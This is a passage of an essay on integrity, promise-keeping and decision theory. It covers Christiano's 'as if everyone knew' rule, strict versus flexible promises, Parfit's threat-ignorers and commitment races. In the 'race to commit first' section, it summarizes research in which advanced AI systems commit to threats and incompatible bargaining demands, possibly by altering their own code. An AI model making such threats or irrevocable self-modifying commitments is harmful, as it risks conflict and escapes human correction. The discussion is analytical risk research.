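| Reputation | Other people hear about the choice |
| Reasoning about what the agent would do | A good reasoner reaches the answer that the agent's own procedure gives |
| Face, voice and manner | An unbiased reading picks up what kind of person the agent is |

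He reasons that the influence of all these sources must add up to 100%. If nearly all of them favour integrity, he can reach about the same decision by replacing them with a single imaginary effect, in which everyone learns from his choice what he is like.

A listener's belief may depend partly on things unrelated to how the agent decides, as when a driver trusts a hitchhiker because his shirt is clean. Observers of the Dutch game show expected nearly the same behavior from finalists who went on to share as from those who went on to grab. Such forecasts can be unbiased and still be too weakly related to the finalists' actual choices to reward anyone for sharing.

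Christiano also notes that some of his reasons matter only because he follows updateless decision theory. These presumably include the listener's reasoning about him, since she finished it before he acted. A causal decision theorist would consider his reputation and future dealings, but not an opinion that his act can no longer change. This is the same disagreement that underlies the dispute about whether paying is rational.

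His other argument is that integrity is efficient, because people who can rely on each other without drawing up explicit commitments can make more deals that benefit both sides. If full integrity is best for everyone together but slightly less is best for him, he is happy to accept the small loss. Full integrity is also simpler than working out when he can get away with less, and it fits emotions people already have, such as the desire to behave honourably. This is persuasive among friends and colleagues, who read one another fairly well and will meet again, but less so for someone who would lose 17 out of 65 each time he dealt with a stranger.

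### A small chance of being found out

People often behave well because someone might find out if they didn't. Christiano doubts that this reason becomes much weaker when discovery is unlikely. He imagines Bob considering whether to treat Alice badly when she has either a 50% or a 5% chance of noticing. The 5% chance may deter Bob about as much as the 50% chance, because Alice may react about ten times as strongly if she does notice.

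He gives three reasons. If Alice wants to discourage bad behaviour that she rarely detects, she has to make the penalty ten times as large to have the same effect. She also has only a tenth as much evidence about how people behave when they will probably get away with it, so each case she discovers changes her opinion nearly ten times as much. Finally, people seem especially suspicious of someone who cheats when he is unlikely to be caught, because they think it shows what he is really like.

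Suppose Bob has a 50% chance of being discovered and would lose 20 if he were, so his expected loss is 10. If the chance is 5% and Alice reacts ten times as strongly, he would lose 200, and his expected loss is still 10. If she reacts only four times as strongly, his expected loss is 4. If the chance is zero, he loses nothing, however angry she would have been. In Christiano's view, the expected loss from behaving badly falls steeply only when the chance of discovery is near zero, so thought experiments in which nobody can ever find out are poor guides to ordinary life. A case is that extreme only if all the listener's sources of belief fail at once.

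One commenter on the essay objected that people can't usually tell how likely an offender thought discovery was. He also doubted that blame works like a system of deterrents, since people get angry without calculating what penalty would discourage others. Christiano acknowledges that imposing a larger penalty may burden Alice disproportionately. Her penalties also have a limit. If she would end the friendship over something she had an even chance of noticing, she has no response ten times as severe for something better hidden. The argument therefore works best for small betrayals, where she can still react more severely.

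### What the rule permits

Christiano's rule allows him to break some promises. If he says he will do something, he tries to do it, but he weighs keeping his word against other harms and benefits. If someone asks him a question and even declining to answer would give away what he wants to hide, he will probably lie. But he will do favours that bring him no direct benefit, because he wants people to be predictably glad to have dealt with him.

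He calls the rule an approximation and gives cases in which one shouldn't take it literally. If he and another person win a prize by thinking of the same number between 1 and 20, he can't make them win by choosing 17 and pretending that the other person therefore knows it. He also wouldn't bomb Moscow over an invasion of Latvia on the theory that being so vindictive guarantees that nobody invades. And he promises not to use complicated reasoning to argue that cheating someone is consistent with integrity.

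Another commenter thought that we shouldn't optimize for a private definition of integrity, since people trust us to the extent that we respect ordinary standards of honesty. His example was telling a friend "I'll be there for you whatever happens." Nearly everyone would abandon a friend who turned out to be a serial killer, but a person who spelled out such exceptions would seem cold and lose trust. Christiano replied that the assurance is straightforward if you mean what the friend will understand by it. A third commenter suggested that the rule already includes ordinary standards, because if you want people to have expected normal decency from you, you should provide it unless you have warned them otherwise.

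This reply deals with the assurance to a friend, but Christiano's readiness to lie is harder to reconcile with ordinary standards. A listener who knows about it has to discount his answers on any subject he might want to keep secret. One reader proposed that he also decline some harmless questions, so that a refusal wouldn't reveal anything. That would take a little effort, but people could then believe whatever he did say.

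Six years later, Christiano still broadly endorsed the essay but held its views with less conviction. He no longer thought that every moral norm had to be justified by its results, and he suspected that his earlier attempts to justify them that way had involved motivated reasoning. He had also become more hesitant about revenge. In the original essay, he was willing to harm people if they had wronged him because they expected no consequences. He now limited this mostly to people who had agreed to a penalty beforehand, for example by signing a contract or putting down a deposit.

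### Whose knowledge counts

"Everyone" includes people one does not want to cooperate with. Hoffman's *Taking integrity literally* considers someone deciding whether to hide Anne Frank's family from the Nazis. If his neighbours knew he was the kind of person who would, they would turn on him, and Christiano's rule seems to count this against hiding the family. Christiano argues, in a reply Hoffman quotes, that one need only imagine the neighbours knowing that he would act subversively if he had drastically opposed views about what is good. Hoffman answers that the Nazis would have punished people for that too. He thinks the neighbours' disappointment has practical weight but almost no moral weight, and that a sound principle has to distinguish the parts of a relationship in which one is trying to inform the other person from those in which one is trying to conceal something.

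In *Deserving Trust, II*, Critch asks himself a question that involves fewer people. When someone has trusted him and is no longer looking, he asks whether that person would still have trusted him if they had imagined what he is about to do. The wishes of neighbours who merely assumed he would conform matter less, because they never gave him anything in reliance on that assumption. But Critch also wants to deserve the trust of the societies and institutions that have given him influence, so an official in a wicked government would still face Hoffman's difficulty.

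Critch distinguishes deserving trust from having a good reputation. When he tells colleagues that he wants their group to be trustworthy, they often agree that they wouldn't want people to think badly of them. He finds this disappointing because managing what people think today does nothing for those who have already relied on the group.

In an earlier proposal, *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (2013), Christiano instead defines a theory that recommends whichever act would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. For example, it recommends keeping a friend's secret, because she would not have confided in someone who followed a theory that recommended betraying her. Christiano argues that the theory can't defeat itself, because by definition any other recommendation would have worse consequences.

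In this version, the friend responds to what the theory recommends, while under the later rule she responds to what this person would do. If she has never heard of the theory or doubts that he follows it, its recommendation has little influence on whether she confides in him, and the argument for keeping the secret weakens. The later rule avoids this problem by having him imagine that she knows what he will do, whether or not she does.

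### Making the rule part of oneself

A listener may also worry about why someone keeps their promises. *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) compares two surgeons in a city short of transplant organs. Andrew finds murder abhorrent, so he would never kill a patient to save several others. Bob wouldn't either, but only because the risk of discovery and the damage to consequentialism's reputation are too great. The essay suggests that most people would rather have Andrew operate on them. Bob might miscalculate the risk, or he might correctly judge that in this case nobody would find out.

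Bob would like patients to choose him too, so he has a consequentialist reason to acquire a side constraint, a limit that he won't cross even when crossing it would have better results. The same suspicion applies to Christiano's integrity if he values it only for its results, because he might later find an argument for an exception. One suggested remedy is for consequentialists to value integrity for its own sake. The essay adds that the change should be nearly irrevocable, since listeners will otherwise expect that a strong enough argument would undo it. How many constraints to adopt depends on how much extra trust each brings and how often it rules out the best act.

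Commenters asked how anyone could make such a change, and how they could prove they had made it. The essay recommends not overriding common-sense moral feelings, which is hardly an irrevocable change. One commenter suggested anger as proof, because people who find lying wrong in itself get angry when someone lies to them, while people who merely calculate that lying is harmful react more calmly. Another replied that a consequentialist could be just as outraged, because they care about the harm. This is the problem of mimics again. Similarly, refusing to sacrifice one person to save five did not predict trustworthiness in trust games.

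### Strict rules and rules with exceptions

Critch's father kept every promise he made to his son. Once he had promised a trip to the sand pit, Critch knew he didn't need to remind him, which spared his father a lot of pestering. If his father had kept only nine promises in ten, Critch would have kept asking about the trip.

Never making exceptions can leave a promisor worse off, though. Suppose that G is 100 and k is 40, and that 5% of the time an emergency adds 200 to the loss from keeping the promise. A strict promisor keeps it anyway. Each time a listener trusts him, he gains 100, loses 40 by keeping the promise and loses another 10 on average to emergencies, which leaves 50. A flexible promisor breaks his promise only in an emergency, so he loses the 40 only 95% of the time and ends with 62 on average. The strict promisor therefore does better only if listeners trust him more than 1.24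 times as often as the flexible one. That is impossible if they trust the flexible one more than 81% of the time, because 1.24 times 81% is over 100%.

| Chance of an emergency | Strict promisor gets | Flexible promisor gets | Strictness pays if listeners trust it more often by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58 | 60.4 | 1.04 |
| 5% | 50 | 62 | 1.24 |
| 10% | 40 | 64 | 1.60 |
| 20% | 20 | 68 | 3.40 |

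The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how quickly a strict rule becomes unattractive when emergencies are common or severe.

A listener who knew how the flexible promisor decides would often trust him anyway. For example, a lender who risks 100 to gain 10 makes 4.5 on average if the borrower repays 95% of the time. But the borrower usually decides what counts as an emergency, and he has a motive to find one. A lender who suspects this will happen 10% of the time expects to lose 1 on average and should refuse. Strictness therefore helps largely because listeners doubt the promisor's judgement, and only partly because of the exceptions themselves.

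When both sides can recognize an emergency, they can write an exception for it into the promise. The promisor could offer 42.1 instead of 40, payable unless there is an emergency. The listener would receive the same amount on average, and the promisor would end with 60 instead of the strict promisor's 50.

Exceptions that only one side knows about cause more trouble. Constantin (2017), in *Response to criticism*, discusses a dispute over a public pledge to give away 10% of one's lifetime income. According to an earlier critic, one man who had taken the pledge said he would un-take it if he stopped thinking it was the best choice. Some commenters defended him by saying he had only extreme cases in mind. But someone who hears a lifetime pledge can't tell which exceptions the speaker has privately attached to it.

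The promisor can't use Christiano's rule to choose a policy until he decides how much to pretend not to know. Once an emergency has arisen, keeping the promise leaves him with −140. If he imagines that the listener would have foreseen a breach and refused him, breaking the promise gives him 0, so he should break it. But if he also pretends not to know whether the emergency will happen, he compares the two policies as a whole, and he should keep the promise if listeners would refuse anyone who makes exceptions. Gauthier's farmer faced the same choice of viewpoint when his luck turned bad.

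Philosophers have argued about a similar trade-off in friendship. Woodcock (2010), in *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, starts from Peter Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist", who acts from ordinary loyalty but would change his way of life if he thought it morally indefensible. Critics object that such a person would leave a friend as soon as he could do more good elsewhere. Elinor Mason replied that he should be rigidly disposed to stay loyal, because his friends would distrust him if he were ready to leave. On her view, he would end a friendship for the greater good only if giving up friendship altogether became best.

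Woodcock thinks this is too rigid. He says one should refuse to help a friend embezzle money from innocent investors, and even end the friendship if necessary, but that this doesn't mean giving up having friends. He thinks people should mostly follow their loyalties but occasionally ask whether a particular friendship is still defensible, though he admits that the right balance is hard to find. The embezzlement case suggests that a friend loses much less trust by refusing to help with a crime than by being ready to leave whenever his time would do more good at a charity.

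Very strict people can also protect themselves by promising less. Christiano observes that the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make them. Many observant Jews add *b'li neder*, "without a vow", when they say they will do something, so that failing to do it won't count as breaking a vow. Promising less keeps a person's promises reliable but gives others fewer to rely on. Christiano also thinks that someone bound only by the literal content of their word is not much more useful as an ally than someone with no scruples.

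### Threats against readable agents

Readability can also be a weakness. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator exploited unconditional cooperators because it could detect that they would cooperate whatever it did. A person known to give in to threats can be exploited in a similar way.

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory*, the skilled blackmailer demands $100 to keep a secret, and leaves refusers alone because each threat costs him a little to make. Refusing is a gamble when the blackmailer is less accurate. Suppose exposure would cost the victim $1,000 and the blackmailer always exposes those who refuse. Each threat then costs a payer $100 and a refuser $1,000, so refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer threatens payers more than ten times as often as refusers. This is like the condition on h/f for promises, with threats in place of lifts. If each threat costs the blackmailer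 $5 to make, he expects to gain by threatening anyone he thinks is more than 5% likely to pay. A refuser is safe only if the blackmailer is at least 95% sure of the refusal, so people who are hard to read may be threatened and exposed even if they were resolved to refuse.

Parfit considers promises and threats together in *Reasons and Persons*. If I say I will do something unless you comply, and doing it would be worse for you, he calls this a warning when it would not be worse for me and a threat when it would. A self-interested person doesn't carry out threats in this sense, so if people are transparent, others wouldn't believe his threats. But he would gain by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries them out. He could then demand the largest share of the benefits from any joint project by threatening to withdraw.

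The defence is to become a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to threats. A threat-fulfiller who can see this has no reason to threaten him, since the threat would fail and the threat-fulfiller would have to carry it out at his own expense. Parfit concludes that if we were all transparent, it would probably be better for each of us to become a "trustworthy threat-ignorer", who keeps promises and ignores threats even at his own expense. He thought the likely benefits heavily outweighed the risks. However, being misread is more dangerous for a threat-ignorer than for a trustworthy person, who loses a bargain. If a threat-fulfiller misreads a threat-ignorer, the threat-ignorer may lose his life, as the man with the coconut did.

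### The race to commit first

If visible commitments are useful, everyone has a reason to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that care only about the consequences of each choice as both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves, whatever wrongdoing led to the situation. When two such agents drive towards each other in a game of Chicken, the first to throw out his steering wheel wins, because the other then does best by swerving, but if both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

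Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each knows when it commits, not necessarily on which acts earlier. An agent that learns of another's commitment before making its own has to adapt to it, which rewards agents for committing before they have thought much about the other side. Together they would do better to learn and think before committing, but each gains by cutting its own thinking short.

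The resulting commitments may conflict even when both sides mean to be fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different definitions of fairness drawn from bargaining theory. Suppose Ada and Ben divide 100, and Ben has no use for more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could hope for, which gives Ada 66.7 and Ben 33.3. If Ada has committed to insisting on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Ben on the Nash solution, they cannot agree because their demands add up to 116.7.

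Kokotajlo considers the objection that people seldom carry out devastating threats. He answers that AI systems might commit themselves more easily than people, by altering their own code, and that reputation might restrain them less, though he isn't certain that the problem is a big one. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly this would have gone if she had been able to commit to it. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) also treats credible commitments as both useful and dangerous. AI systems could use them to cooperate only with others that have made the same commitment, or to lock in incompatible demands.

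A promise to repay a favour creates less of this danger than a demand does. The listener benefits from the promise and can refuse it, and two people can both promise to return help without their promises conflicting. An agent can therefore make its promise-keeping visible early and take longer to decide which demands it will never give up. Racing to commit first is also less appealing if many other agents ignore threats, because the first agent to do so may then end up with only a conflict.

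### Stating one's principles

Most people can only describe their decision procedure to others, not show it. Habryka (2019), in *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality*, defines integrity as acting on one's stated beliefs. He thinks much of the skill is predicting one's own actions accurately and communicating those predictions clearly. Someone whose professed principles have little to do with his real motives will sooner or later act against those principles.

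Hoffman thinks people can get better at such predictions. He used to underestimate how late he would be, as many people do. He now imagines watching himself carry out his plan without being able to hurry, and he quite often arrives before the time he gave. A promisor could use the same exercise to predict what he will do at the cash machine, instead of what he would like to do.

Describing a decision procedure proves little by itself, since someone who breaks promises can publish fine principles too. Raemon (2022), in *Clarifying Your Principles*, advises people to assume that they won't stand up for their principles when it is inconvenient, because most people don't. Observers may read an organization's principles and still predict that it will follow its incentives. It becomes easier to trust each time it visibly acts against those incentives, and its stated principles help observers know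 what actions to look for.

Habryka calls integrity a "double-edged sword" because public principles also make it harder to change one's mind. People who are punished whenever their actions stop matching what they used to say will probably hold on to their old principles long after the evidence stops supporting them. A large public can hold someone only to simple principles, because many people will misunderstand complicated ones. An organization that keeps being misunderstood may stop explaining itself. Habryka recommends that people answer to a small group that examines their actions closely, such as auditors or a board, preferably in a way that outsiders can observe. Such a group could also judge whether an emergency was real, which would make a flexible rule easier to trust. But if its members think too much like the person they are judging, they may miss that person's inconsistencies.

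Raemon's answer to the pressure is to announce changes of principle openly. He quotes another writer who doesn't mind people abandoning their principles if they announce it, but complains that they nearly always do it silently. Raemon also recommends telling people plainly when they can't rely on you. He used to be bad at keeping secrets, so he wrote a public post about it and warned people who seemed about to confide in him. An organization that can't live up to what people expect of it can do the same, which he compares to declaring bankruptcy.

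Such an announcement protects only people who have not yet relied on the speaker. If a traveller declares in town that he no longer believes in paying for lifts, the next driver can refuse him, but the traveller still owes $1,000 to the driver who brought him home.
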